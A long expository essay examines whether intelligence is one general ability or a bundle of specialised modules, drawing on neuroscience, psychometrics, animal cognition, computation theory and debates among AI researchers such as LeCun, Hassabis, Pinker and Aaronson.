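The best evidence for separate parts comes from double dissociations. Suppose one patient can no longer recognise faces but reads normally. That alone doesn't show that the brain handles faces and reading separately, since recognising faces might be harder and so suffer first from any damage. If a second patient can recognise faces but can't read, however, a difference in difficulty can't explain both cases. Neurologists have described people who lost only their ability to recognise faces, to see colour or to see motion.

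A double dissociation doesn't show that either part is useful alone. One car may have a flat tyre and a good engine, and another may have good tyres and a dead engine. Tyres and engines are clearly separate, but neither car can be driven.

The neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko has studied one such separation, between language and other thought, for more than a decade. She first finds each volunteer's language areas, then tests what else those areas respond to. The volunteer lies in a scanner that tracks blood oxygen, a sign of brain activity, and reads sentences and lists of made-up words. The areas that respond more to the sentences make up that person's language network. Their positions vary between people, so averaging many brains can mix them with neighbouring areas that have other functions. *The language network responds robustly to sentences across tasks* tested this method on 52 people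 and found that each person's language areas were the same whether they were simply reading, remembering words or answering questions about meaning.

In *Functional specificity for high-level linguistic processing in the human brain*, Fedorenko, Behr and Kanwisher (2011) then measured these areas during arithmetic, music, and tests of working memory and self-control, and found little or no response. A later summary, *The role of domain-general cognitive control in language comprehension*, mentions one exception, a region in the left frontal lobe.

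Logic is a harder test, because a logical argument has a structure much like a sentence's. Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, gave volunteers in a scanner three kinds of problem. In the first, volunteers worked out the rule that turned one list of numbers into another, such as 5, 7 into 7, 5, 7. For comparison, they also applied rules they had been given. In the second, they judged easy arguments of the form "if A then B; A; so B" and harder ones of the form "if A then B; not B; so not A". Both take about the same amount of reading, so extra brain activity during the harder ones should come from the deduction. In the third, they solved puzzles with geometric patterns.

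The language network's signal was 1.55 percentage points higher for sentences than for made-up words, but only 0.26 points higher for finding a rule than for applying one. It was not reliably higher for harder arguments and puzzles than for easier ones. The network did respond to the arguments, since people need it to read them.

Scans can't show whether reasoning needs the language network, so Kean and colleagues also tested two people, S.A. and G.S., with severe aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage. They could not reliably tell who did what to whom in a sentence like "The diver splashed the dolphin". Yet S.A. found 19 of 25 number rules and G.S. found 39 of 40, about as many as people without brain damage. On the pattern puzzles they scored 2.3 and 1.8 standard deviations above the average for their ages, which would put both in roughly the top 4 per cent.

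*Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) describes the other half of the double dissociation, people who have good language but impaired reasoning. Some have had brain injuries, and others have genetic conditions such as Williams syndrome, which causes intellectual disability but largely spares language.

Critics reply that people with worse aphasia also tend to do worse on other mental tests. Kean and colleagues attribute this to strokes, which often damage neighbouring brain areas together. Two patients are a small sample, but intact reasoning in even one person who has lost nearly all grammar is hard to explain if reasoning depends on grammar. A more serious limit is that both patients had used language for decades before their injuries, which may have helped them learn to reason. Some deaf children have little contact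 with any language for years because their parents don't sign. According to Fedorenko and colleagues, these children still learn mathematics and build rich knowledge of the world, although some kinds of reasoning develop late. Watumull disputes the separation of language from thought, arguing in *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool* that language creates thoughts, mainly for communicating with oneself.

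The same experiments revealed a more general system. Finding number rules and solving pattern puzzles both activated the multiple demand network, a set of areas on both sides of the brain that respond to almost any difficult task, including arithmetic and reading computer code. Damage to this network lowers people's scores on tests that involve solving unfamiliar problems. But the harder logical arguments activated a different set of areas, and reasoning about other people's beliefs uses yet another network.

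The brain therefore has specialised parts, but they would make poor separate products. Kean and colleagues point out that language has to interact constantly with knowledge and reasoning, because people need something to say and have to make sense of what they hear. A translator, a lawyer and a novelist all use the language network, but none of them could do their job with that network alone.

### How researchers extract a general factor

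The psychologist Charles Spearman reported in 1904 that scores on different mental tests correlate positively. Someone with a large vocabulary is more likely than average to be good at arithmetic and at imagining how a shape would look if rotated. Researchers have found this pattern, called the positive manifold, in many populations and with many kinds of test. A correlation of 0 means that scores on one test don't help predict scores on another, and a correlation of 1 means that they predict them perfectly.

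Spearman explained the pattern with a general factor, *g*. In the simplest version, each score depends partly on *g* and partly on something specific to that test. A test's loading, λ, is its correlation with *g*. If *g* is all that two tests have in common, their correlation is the product of their loadings.

Suppose vocabulary correlates at 0.72 with arithmetic and 0.63 with shape rotation, and arithmetic and rotation correlate at 0.56. (Real correlations are usually lower.) Then, numbering the tests in that order:

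λ₁λ₂ = 0.72, λ₁λ₃ = 0.63, λ₂λ₃ = 0.56

Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third gives λ₁² = 0.72 × 0.63 ÷ 0.56 = 0.81, so vocabulary has a loading of 0.9. The loadings of arithmetic and rotation are 0.8 and 0.7. The square of a test's loading is the share of its variation that *g* accounts for. This is 81 per cent for vocabulary, 64 per cent for arithmetic and 49 per cent for rotation, or about 65 per cent on average.

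Three positive correlations can usually be fitted in this way, so the fit proves little. A fourth test provides a check. If it correlates at 0.54 with vocabulary, its loading must be 0.54 ÷ 0.9 = 0.6, and it should correlate at 0.48 with arithmetic and 0.42 with rotation. When real correlations differ from such predictions, researchers add more factors. The most widely used model has three levels. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) describes them as *g* at the top, broad abilities such as memory and processing speed below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom.

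This arithmetic doesn't identify what *g* is. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, contrast temperature with an economic index. Temperature causes the readings of several thermometers to rise and fall together. An economic index also summarises many numbers that tend to move together, but it doesn't cause companies to succeed. After a century of research, psychologists still disagree about whether *g* is more like temperature or the index. Proposed single causes include brain size, working memory and the speed at which the brain handles information, but none is generally accepted.

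### Tests that share many small abilities

The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that a general factor can appear even if nobody has a general ability. Suppose the mind contains 100 small abilities that vary independently from person to person, all by the same amount. Each test draws on 60 of them, chosen at random, and a person's score is the sum of those 60.

If two tests each draw at random on 60 of a mind's 100 unrelated abilities, about 60 per cent of the abilities in one test will also be in the other, so they will share about 36. The variation in each score comes from 60 abilities, and the shared variation comes from 36, so the scores correlate at about 36 ÷ 60 = 0.6. A researcher who gave many such tests would find a strong general factor, even though the abilities are unrelated. More generally, if one test uses a proportion *p* of the abilities and another uses *q*, they correlate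 at about √(*pq*).

The abilities are independent, but this supports the bundle argument less than it first seems to, because they aren't abilities that anyone would buy a machine for. An engineer who wanted a machine for the first test alone would have to build 60 of the 100 parts, and those would include 36 of the 60 needed for the second test.

The psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck raised three objections. First, some very narrow tests have high loadings on *g*. The formula implies that they should have low loadings, since a test that uses 10 of the abilities and one that uses 90 should correlate at only 0.3. Second, similar tests, such as repeating digits forwards and backwards, sometimes correlate less than tests that seem unrelated. Third, if every task uses so many parts, brain damage should cause general problems, but it sometimes causes very specific ones. Van der Maas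 and colleagues think the evidence behind these objections is less certain than it sounds. The third objection, at least, matches the cases of S.A. and G.S. and counts against a version in which every test samples freely from the whole mind. It is weaker evidence against a version in which tests share some general parts and use others of their own.

### Abilities that help each other grow

Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, suggest another explanation, which is that mental abilities improve one another as they develop. Better short-term memory helps a child learn better strategies, for example, and better strategies make memory more efficient. Similarly, if researchers measured the water quality, plants and fish in many lakes, they might find that lakes that did well on one measure did well on the rest. They would not need a general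 lake factor to explain this, because clean water helps plants, plants shelter fish, and so on.

They adapted an equation that biologists use for species that benefit each other. The level of ability *i*, written *x*ᵢ, changes over time as follows:

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *a*ᵢ*x*ᵢ(1 − *x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ) + *a*ᵢ Σ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ*x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ

The first part describes growth that slows as the ability approaches its own limit, *K*ᵢ, at a speed that depends on *a*ᵢ. The second part adds the help from every other ability *j*, and *M*ᵢⱼ is the strength of that help. Growth stops when

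*x*ᵢ = *K*ᵢ + Σ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ

so each ability ends up at its own limit plus a small fraction of all the others.

Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each. The limits averaged 3 and were independent, so a person with a high limit for memory was no more likely than anyone else to have a high limit for language. The abilities were uncorrelated when they didn't affect each other, but correlated at about 0.5 when every *M*ᵢⱼ was 0.05. A single general factor then fitted the scores well, even though the simulation contained no *g*. Each ability gains from all 15 others, so its final level depends partly on the total of the person's 16 limits. One person may have a high total because of an excellent memory, and another because of a gift for language. The result also held when some abilities hindered each other.

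In a further simulation, the abilities did not interact, but their limits were correlated, as they would be if they shared a single underlying cause. The pattern of scores was almost the same as when the abilities interacted. In simple cases, the two models imply exactly the same correlations, so no analysis of scores from a single point in time could distinguish them.

The equation also gives an idea of the level one ability would reach if it were built alone. With all 16 present, the average ability reaches 12, because 3 + 15 × 0.05 × 12 = 12. Without the others, it would reach only 3. If just one of the 16 were missing from the start, the rest would reach 10. Taken literally, the equation also implies that the others would fall to 10 when an adult loses an ability, which fits badly with two patients who lost most of their language and still reasoned very well. The model is more plausible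 as an account of how abilities grow than of what maintains them afterwards.

Researchers can distinguish the explanations better by following people over time. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development* studied 785 people aged 14 to 25, most of whom took the tests twice, about 18 months apart. Those who began with larger vocabularies improved more at reasoning puzzles, and those who began with better reasoning gained more vocabulary. A model in which the abilities help each other fitted these changes better than one based on *g*. Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, found the same in 227 children aged 6 to 8. Something else, such as a good school, could have contributed to both gains, because neither study tested whether teaching people vocabulary improves their reasoning.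 One critic has argued that *g* is stable by the age of three, too early for years of mutual help to have produced it, though two of the theory's proponents have published a rebuttal.

Some people use the positive manifold to argue against massive modularity, since there is no obvious reason why separate modules would be good or bad together. Defenders of modularity can answer, much as Thomson did, that modules share parts. So a general factor doesn't prove that there is one general mechanism. But in the rival explanations, abilities either overlap or need each other to develop, so they are not much like a set of separate machines.

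### Beliefs that draw on everything

Fodor had a different reason to doubt that thought as a whole is modular. He argued in 1983 that anything a person knows can turn out to bear on what they should believe. A person who wonders whether a neighbour is away might think of the post piling up, the dates of the school holidays or a remark about Portugal last month. In science too, he wrote, "our botany constrains our astronomy" if someone can find the connection. People also judge an idea by how simple it is and how well it fits with everything else they believe. A sealed module can't reason in these ways because it has no access to the rest of what the person knows.

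In 2000, Fodor raised another problem. If the mind had only specialised modules, something would have to decide which module should receive each piece of information. This mechanism would have to deal with every subject, so it couldn't be a specialised module itself.

Carruthers answers the first argument by weakening the requirement, so that a module may use some outside information but not all of it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, this doesn't refute Fodor's conclusion about modules as he defined them. Barrett answers the routing problem by arguing that no router is necessary. Modules could post their results in a shared workspace, and each module could respond only to the results that fit it, as an enzyme binds only to certain molecules. This seems workable, but it makes the workspace a general part of the mind and requires all the modules to use formats that others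 can read.

Another proposal is that language combines information from different modules, since a single sentence can mention a colour, a place and a person's motives. Evidence from aphasia counts against this. Fedorenko and colleagues argue that people who have lost nearly all their language can still combine information about different subjects, so something other than language probably does the combining in adults.

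### Apes, toddlers and other animals

If human intelligence were just more of one general ability, people should outdo other apes by a similar margin on every kind of task. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested this in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* with 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. Some tasks were about the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward, comparing quantities and choosing a tool that would work. Others were social, such as learning a solution by watching someone or following a person's gaze.

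The children and chimpanzees both scored about 68 per cent on the physical tasks, and the orangutans scored 59 per cent. On the social tasks, the children scored 74 per cent, the chimpanzees 36 and the orangutans 33. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans evolved special skills for learning from each other, which later give them access to their culture's knowledge.

The primatologist Christophe Boesch objected that the comparison was unfair because the children dealt with an adult of their own species, while the apes were captive and dealt with a human. Even if the gap is real, it doesn't clearly support the view that the mind is a bundle of separate abilities. Learning from other people helps with almost any task, and by adulthood humans are far ahead of chimpanzees on physical problems too. A single specialised skill may therefore have made humans better at many different kinds of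 task.

The averages also don't show whether the same individuals did well on everything. Herrmann and colleagues analysed this in 2010 and found no single general factor. The children's scores formed separate spatial, physical and social factors, and the chimpanzees' formed two. Other researchers have found a general factor in animals. Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik reviewed this research in *The evolution of general intelligence* (2017) and concluded that results from rodents and primates are consistent with general intelligence. They warned that a general factor in animals' scores needs further checks, since a bold or hungry animal may do better on every test that offers food.

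Burkart and colleagues also suggest a way for general intelligence and modules to coexist. Some modules develop automatically, with much the same content in every member of the species. Others are learned skills that have become fast and automatic with practice. Reading is an example of the second kind, since it is too recent to have evolved, but an experienced reader can't look at a word without reading it. A mind can therefore acquire many specialised skills through a more general ability to learn.

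### The limits of human expertise

Kilov (2026) argues in *Emergence is Overrated* that human intelligence is largely an "archipelago" of separate skills, in which training on one task does little to improve performance on another. Even experts' abilities are narrower than their reputations suggest. Kilov cites a study in which surgeons' years of practice had no correlation with their scores on a surgical simulator, and another in which radiologists were no better than anyone else at finding Wally in the *Where's Wally?* books. Neurologists do poorly when they diagnose heart conditions. Chess masters remember positions from real games far better than beginners do, but lose most of that advantage when the pieces are placed at random. Expertise can even be a handicap. When researchers changed the rules of bridge, the best players had the most trouble adapting.

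People are also bad at noticing that two problems have the same solution. In a well-known experiment, volunteers had to work out how to destroy a tumour with rays without harming the healthy tissue around it. The answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Some volunteers had first read a story about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along many roads. In one version, only 3 of 15 who had read the story found the answer without being told to use it. When the researchers told volunteers to use the story, most solved the problem, and in one version all of them did. This qualifies Fodor's argument that anything people know may be relevant to what they believe, because people often fail to use relevant knowledge.

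Kilov concludes that if people count as intelligent, then a system of millions of specialised modules should count as a general intelligence too. He grants that some scientists apply one principle across many fields, but he thinks this is unusual and that most experts look flexible because they have already seen so many cases.

This evidence is mostly about competence, or what people can do now, and much less about their capacity to learn. A neurologist could have become a cardiologist with the same memory, eyesight and language, just as the accountant could have trained as a nurse. Poor transfer between learned skills is therefore compatible with a single general ability to learn. The evidence also tends to compare experts with other experts. A neurologist may do badly on heart cases by a cardiologist's standards and still do much better than someone who never studied medicine.

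### Division by task or by function

Fodor distinguished horizontal faculties, such as memory and judgement, which work on any subject, from vertical faculties, which each handle a single subject, such as faces or music. Horizontal faculties correspond to division by function, and vertical ones roughly to division by task. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces the horizontal view back to Plato and Aristotle, while the vertical view seems to be only about two centuries old.

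Fedorenko's findings support a division by function, because hundreds of jobs need the language network and many also need the multiple demand network. The loss of face recognition comes closer to a division by task, and a machine that only recognises faces is a useful product. Thomson's model undermines a division by task because different tasks use the same parts. The mutualism model also undermines it, because a child who lacked one ability would develop the others less well. The ape study points to a specialised function, learning from others, which serves nearly every task.

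Only the research on expertise clearly supports a division by task, and it does so for skills that people have already learned. A developer could copy those skills one at a time, and a collection of them might do much of today's work. But the collection would lack a person's ability to learn a new job when one appeared.

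## Whether computation escapes the trade-offs of physical machines

Even if human abilities share parts, AI developers might still have to build separate systems for them, as engineers had to build different machines for flying and diving. That depends on whether the trade-offs of physical machines also apply to computation. The digital computer is the best evidence that they don't, because one computer does work that once took many separate devices.

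### One machine for many jobs

In 1936, the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a long tape, following a fixed table of rules. One table makes the machine add, and another makes it sort names. Turing then showed that a single table can produce a universal machine, which reads a description of any other machine from its tape and carries out that machine's rules on the data that follow.

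Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, define universality in a single equation. In simplified form, suppose someone numbers all the possible machines *T*₁, *T*₂ and so on. A machine *U* is universal if, for every number *i* and every input *p*,

*U*(*ip*) = *T*ᵢ(*p*)

If *U* receives the code for machine *i* followed by some data, it produces the same output machine *i* would produce from those data.

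Turing wrote in *Intelligent Machinery* (1948) that there is no need for a different machine for each job, because the office work of programming one universal machine replaces the engineering work of building many special ones. He repeated the point in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) with the qualification "considerations of speed apart".

A wing works because of its shape and stiffness, so turning it into a wheel would mean rebuilding it. A computer's behaviour depends on a pattern stored in its memory, which it can overwrite in a fraction of a second. The programs it isn't using also interfere very little with the one it is running. A penguin has to carry its flippers when it walks, but a laptop translates a letter just as fast with a chess program on its disk as without one. This answers part of Kelly's comparison with the Swiss army knife, whose blades all have to fit in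 one handle.

Turing's result has two limits. It covers only the processing of information, so a computer that controls a crane still needs the crane. It also applies to machines, not programs. A laptop with a chess program and a translation program has two specialized programs, and neither helps the other. The result removes one reason to expect separate machines, but leaves open whether a single program can do both jobs well.

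### What universality costs

A universal machine needs extra steps to imitate another machine, but this overhead grows slowly with the length of the computation. No physical device can do the work of every other device with comparably little overhead. Fred Hennie and Richard Stearns proved in 1966 that a universal machine with two tapes can imitate *t* steps of another machine in a number of steps roughly proportional to *t* log *t*. For a million steps, log₂ *t* is about 20, so the imitation takes about 20 million steps, multiplied by a constant that depends on the machine being imitated.

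Real chips show the trade-off more directly. In *Understanding Sources of Inefficiency in General-Purpose Chips*, Hameed, Qadeer and colleagues (2010) found that a general-purpose chip with four processors used about 500 times as much energy to compress high-definition video as a chip designed only for that job. A general processor has to fetch each instruction from memory, decode it and move numbers around before it does any arithmetic. Even after the researchers added broadly useful improvements, more than 90 per cent of the energy still went on this overhead.

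That gap is much larger than the one between a walker and a cyclist. People still buy general processors because mass production keeps their price low and because the same chip can be used when a program changes. A dedicated circuit is worth designing when the job is fixed and very common. Phones have dedicated circuits for video and a general processor for everything else.

AI systems run mostly on chips specialised for a kind of arithmetic rather than for a particular task. Google's Tensor Processing Unit is built to multiply large grids of numbers, which makes up most of the work in a neural network, a model that passes numbers through layers of simple connected units. Jouppi, Young and colleagues (2017), in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*, found it 15 to 30 times faster on average than ordinary processors and graphics chips of its generation. Their test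 programs included parts of Google's translation and search systems and of AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go. One specialised chip could run them all because they needed the same arithmetic. AI chips have become more specialised, and during the same period the models that run on them have become more general.

### A small case of the no-free-lunch theorem

Most AI systems now learn from data, so a universal computer isn't much help with the bundle argument unless one method of learning can also serve many tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues think the no-free-lunch theorem, which Chollet also used, counts against that possibility. In the version the mathematician David Wolpert proved in 1996, all learning methods have the same average accuracy on unseen examples across every possible labelling.

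To see why, suppose there are four kinds of mushroom, A, B, C and D, each either edible or poisonous. There are 2⁴ = 16 possible labellings. If a learner finds out that A and B are edible and has to predict C and D, four labellings remain possible. The table shows the number of correct predictions made by two learners, one that expects C and D to be edible too and one that expects them to be poisonous.

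| Truth about C and D | Correct if the learner predicts two edible | Correct if the learner predicts two poisonous |
|---|---|---|
| Both edible | 2 | 0 |
| Only C edible | 1 | 1 |
| Only D edible | 1 | 1 |
| Both poisonous | 0 | 2 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

Each learner gets half of its predictions right on average. A more sophisticated method would do no better, because the four cases look identical until someone tests C and D. This holds whatever labels A and B have, so every learner averages 50 per cent over the 16 labellings. Ebtekar and colleagues show that with *n* possible inputs, *k* possible labels and *m* inputs already seen, *k*ⁿ⁻ᵐ labellings fit the data, and *k*ⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of them assign any given label to a particular unseen input. The chance of a correct prediction is therefore always 1/*k*.

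People find this hard to accept because they bring expectations to a problem without noticing. Ebtekar and colleagues ask the reader to imagine a rule that turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in that range. It turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11. Most people would guess that it turns 0 into 0. But the formula *x* + (*x* − 4)(*x* − 8)(*x* − 11), with the remainder taken after dividing by 19, also fits all three examples, and it turns 0 into 9. About 288 quintillion rules fit, and equal numbers of them give each of the 19 possible answers for 0. The preference for the simple rule can't come from the examples, since both formulas fit them. Researchers call such a preference an inductive bias.

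The preference also cannot come entirely from earlier experience, because the theorem applies equally to learning which biases work. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with a toy version of evolution. Every creature is born with one of the possible rules. Each day the creatures are tested on one number, and those whose rule gives the wrong answer die. If the original population contains all the rules in equal numbers, after three days every survivor answers correctly for 4, 8 and 11, but only 1 in 19 will survive a new number on day four. Natural selection can favour creatures that cope well with new problems only if such creatures were already more common than they would be by chance. The researchers suggest that they were, because simple processes arise more often than complicated ones when molecules rearrange themselves.

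### A world with regularities

The theorem's average gives equal weight to every labelling, and nearly all labellings are random noise. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, make this precise with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string of data. A string with a pattern has a short program, such as "print 01 five hundred times". But if someone picks a string at random, the chance that a program at least *k* bits shorter can produce it is at most 2¹⁻ᵏ, which is less than 1 in 1,000 when *k* is 11.

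Real data are very different from randomly labelled data. Goldblum and colleagues used trained neural networks to compress the labels of ordinary data sets, and saved so much space that they could rule out random labelling with extremely high confidence. They also tested whether a network's bias suits only the kind of data it was designed for. They rearranged tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and web page clicks into images, and gave them to networks designed for computer vision. Although the data had no spatial structure, the networks fitted the true labels better than random ones, and the researchers could prove that much of this success would carry over to new examples.

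A preference for simplicity seems to explain part of this. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, consider every way of assigning 0 or 1 to the 128 possible strings of seven binary digits. Averaged over all these assignments, a neural network does no better than chance, as the theorem requires. It does much better than chance on the simpler assignments, but this is offset by worse results on complicated ones that people rarely care about.

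Ebtekar and colleagues agree that real data have structure but object that this doesn't fully answer the theorem. Whether a pattern counts as simple depends on the language used to describe it, and a method's past success doesn't prove that it will keep succeeding. This is the old philosophical problem of justifying predictions from experience, and it applies equally to specialists. A system that predicts protein shapes also relies on the next protein resembling earlier ones. So the theorem does not favour specialists over general systems. It implies that a learner has to suit its problems, but does not determine how many useful problems one learner can suit.

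### What generality costs a learner

Goldfeder and colleagues have a better argument, which doesn't need the theorem. They say that with a finite amount of energy, a system that learns a few tasks should outperform one that spreads the same energy over infinitely many, since each task's share falls towards zero. This is correct if every task has to be learned from scratch, but it can fail if tasks share parts. Suppose each of 100 tasks takes 100 units of work, and 90 of those units go to something all the tasks need, such as learning to read. A hundred separate systems would take 10,000 units, whereas one system that did the common work once would take 90 + 100 × 10 = 1,090. Real tasks fall somewhere between full overlap and none, and they can also interfere with each other, so only experiments can show which effect is larger.

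Some simple mathematics shows what a general learner has to give up even when tasks have nothing in common. Imagine a program that predicts a sequence of symbols by giving a probability to each possible next symbol. One way to score it is to charge it 1 bit when it gave a probability of 1/2 to what actually came next, 2 bits when it gave 1/4, and so on, so a lower total is better. Now combine many specialist predictors into one by averaging their predictions, with more influence for those that have done well so far. If specialist *i* started with a weight of *w*ᵢ, then

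total loss of the combination − total loss of specialist *i* ≤ log₂(1/*w*ᵢ)

A combination of 1,024 specialists with equal starting weights loses at most 10 bits more than the best of them, which is the loss from guessing ten fair coin tosses. This limit is the same for a hundred symbols or a billion, so the combination needs very little extra data to identify the specialist that suits the problem. However, it has to run all 1,024 specialists, which takes about a thousand times as much computation as running the right one alone.

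In 1964, Ray Solomonoff extended this idea by combining every possible program, halving a program's starting weight for each extra bit of its length. No computer can carry this out exactly, but it serves as an ideal of what a general learner could achieve with unlimited computing power. Ebtekar and colleagues give this ideal learner all the information its users have and prove that another program can predict substantially better only if its code contains further information about the data. A program that already contained next year's sports results would predict them better, but nobody can write it in advance. They see early evidence that modern AI models roughly approximate this ideal, although other researchers dispute whether it is the right one.

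In practice, a specialist keeps two advantages over a general system. It may have knowledge that the general system lacks, though someone could often supply that knowledge. It also doesn't use computation on possibilities that never occur in its field. Goldfeder and colleagues give planning as an example. Many planning problems take an impractical amount of time in the worst case, but an agent that handles only a narrow range of situations can use their structure to avoid the worst cases.

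Extra computing power and data can improve a general system at many tasks at once, whereas extra fuel won't get a car up a staircase. A specialised system given the same resources may still be better at its own task. But a general system only has to beat people to refute Kelly's prediction, and human brains don't get more powerful as computing gets cheaper.

### General and universal intelligence

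In December 2025, Yann LeCun brought the question of how general human intelligence is to a wide audience. Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided?* (2025) quotes him saying on a podcast that human generality is "simply an illusion", because people can't imagine the problems that are beyond them. His main example was chess. The Decoder reports him saying that people are terrible at it because they can't hold enough possible sequences of moves in memory.

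Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". He based his claim about what the brain can learn in principle on the idea that brains and large AI models are both approximately Turing machines. He also found it remarkable that people had invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv replied in their February 2026 paper. They distinguish universal intelligence from general intelligence but deny that either term describes people. They define universal intelligence as the ability to act intelligently in every computable environment, and general intelligence as the ability to adapt to any computable task given enough time and resources. They doubt that brains are equivalent to Turing machines, and think it would matter little in practice if they were.

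They are right on this point, because universality is a very low standard. The cheap chip in a washing machine would be universal if it had enough memory. If a chess program takes a billion steps to choose a move, someone following it with pencil and paper at one step per second would need about 32 years. If people are general in any useful sense, it is because of what they can learn in a realistic amount of time. Hassabis's examples of science and aircraft support that claim much better than his appeal to Turing does.

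Universal intelligence has a formal definition. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, set out to measure "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An environment here can be any game, test or job that sends the agent observations and rewards in response to its actions. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and earns a dollar if it is right. Always guessing one head is best if the coins are fair. If they are biased, an intelligent agent will eventually notice and change its guess. *A Measure of Explanatory Effectiveness* (2023) gives the full formula:

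ϒ(π) = Σ 2⁻ᴷ⁽ᵘ⁾ *V*ᵤ(π)

π stands for the agent and *u* for an environment. *V*ᵤ(π) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, and no environment gives a total reward of more than 1. *K*(*u*) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that describes it. The sum covers all computable environments that meet the limit on rewards. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one millionth.

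The formula avoids a no-free-lunch result by giving simple environments more weight, so an agent gains more from doing well in them than it loses by doing badly in complicated ones. A specialist scores poorly because it earns rewards in very few environments. Legg and Hutter note that if someone changed the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat him in 1997, would be useless until people reprogrammed it.

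Goldfeder and colleagues reject this definition as unfeasible because no finite system could be strong in every computable environment. But one agent can still score higher than another when both are far from the maximum. One weakness of the formula is that nobody can calculate *K* in general, so nobody can calculate an agent's exact score. Another is that it gives the most weight to extremely simple environments, few of which resemble people's jobs.

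The two sides disagree less about AI than their dispute over the word "general" suggests. Goldfeder and colleagues propose a different goal for the field, superhuman adaptable intelligence, meaning a system that can adapt to outperform people at any task people can do and can also learn useful tasks that people can't. They would measure it by how fast it learns. Such a system could learn at least as wide a range of tasks as a person, and most people would probably call it generally intelligent. Goldfeder and colleagues expect it to consist of many specialised modules, but that is a claim about how to build it, not about how broadly it can learn.

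### Whether general intelligence names a mechanism

Pinker goes further than LeCun and calls the concept of general intelligence meaningless in a debate that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson published as *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022). He accepts that people's test scores share a general factor, but compares it to horsepower, a useful measurement that doesn't explain how a car moves. If intelligence means using information to reach a goal in an environment, he argues, there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. For example, a basketball strategy that is clever for a team trying to win would be stupid if the team were trying to lose.

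Aaronson replied that he couldn't define general intelligence either, but could describe a machine that nearly everyone would call superintelligent. It would say whatever Albert Einstein would have said, a thousand times faster, so a year of his thinking would take about nine hours. Given what Einstein knew in 1904, it would discover special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. If thinking is computation, such a machine is possible at least in principle, because it could simulate Einstein's brain neuron by neuron. Aaronson then added sped-up copies of other scientists and writers, and asked what would be left for the original humans to do.

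Pinker answered that "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein", citing his views on quantum physics and world government. He also doubted that speed would help much. The number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity. If each extra bit doubles the number of candidates, a search that runs a thousand times faster reaches theories only about ten bits longer. Scientists also have to wait for experiments, however fast they think. Aaronson pointed out that the simulated Einstein would have the real one's talent for finding shortcuts through the space of theories, as well as the extra speed. This seems a good answer to the point about search, but it doesn't address the delay from experiments.

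In a second round, *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, Pinker compared superintelligence with Superman's superpowers. Engineers have built machines that fly, machines that see X-rays and very strong machines, but each uses its own technology, and no single "superpower" explains them all. He also said that even a single task, such as driving, can be extremely hard for machines, and that the nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners people once predicted never arrived. Aaronson imagined a nineteenth-century sceptic who hears about a device for talking to friends, playing music, keeping a calendar and doing difficult calculations. The sceptic could reasonably ask why anyone would combine such different abilities, as if one "superpower" could provide them all. Aaronson thought this was sensible advice for engineers starting such a project, but not proof that the device was impossible.

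The computer is a strong counterexample to Pinker's general point, since one mechanism, fetching and carrying out stored instructions, underlies all those uses. But it doesn't prove that intelligence works the same way, because people still had to write a separate program for each use.

Pinker also wrote, mistakenly, that no logician had outlined a normative model of general intelligence, meaning an account of what an ideally intelligent system would do. *A Measure of Explanatory Effectiveness* describes one from 2005, Marcus Hutter's AIXI, which combines Solomonoff's method of prediction with a rule for choosing the action with the best expected result. Nobody can build AIXI, because no computer can carry out Solomonoff's method. So Pinker's complaint that the term doesn't name a working mechanism still holds, at least for theories of this kind. His predictions about the technology have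 held up less well. In 2022 he observed that nobody was using GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of the time, to answer email or write legal briefs, but people now use its successors for both.

### Who designed the specialised machines

People designed the aircraft and submarines that the bundle argument treats as evidence that specialised devices are enough. *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that a peregrine falcon can dive through the air at 240 miles per hour and a sperm whale can dive miles below the surface of the sea, but neither could survive the other's dive. People have flown faster than the falcon and dived deeper than the whale, inside metal shells that they designed without any special instinct for flying or diving. On this view, the variety of specialised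 machines is evidence of one general ability in their designers.

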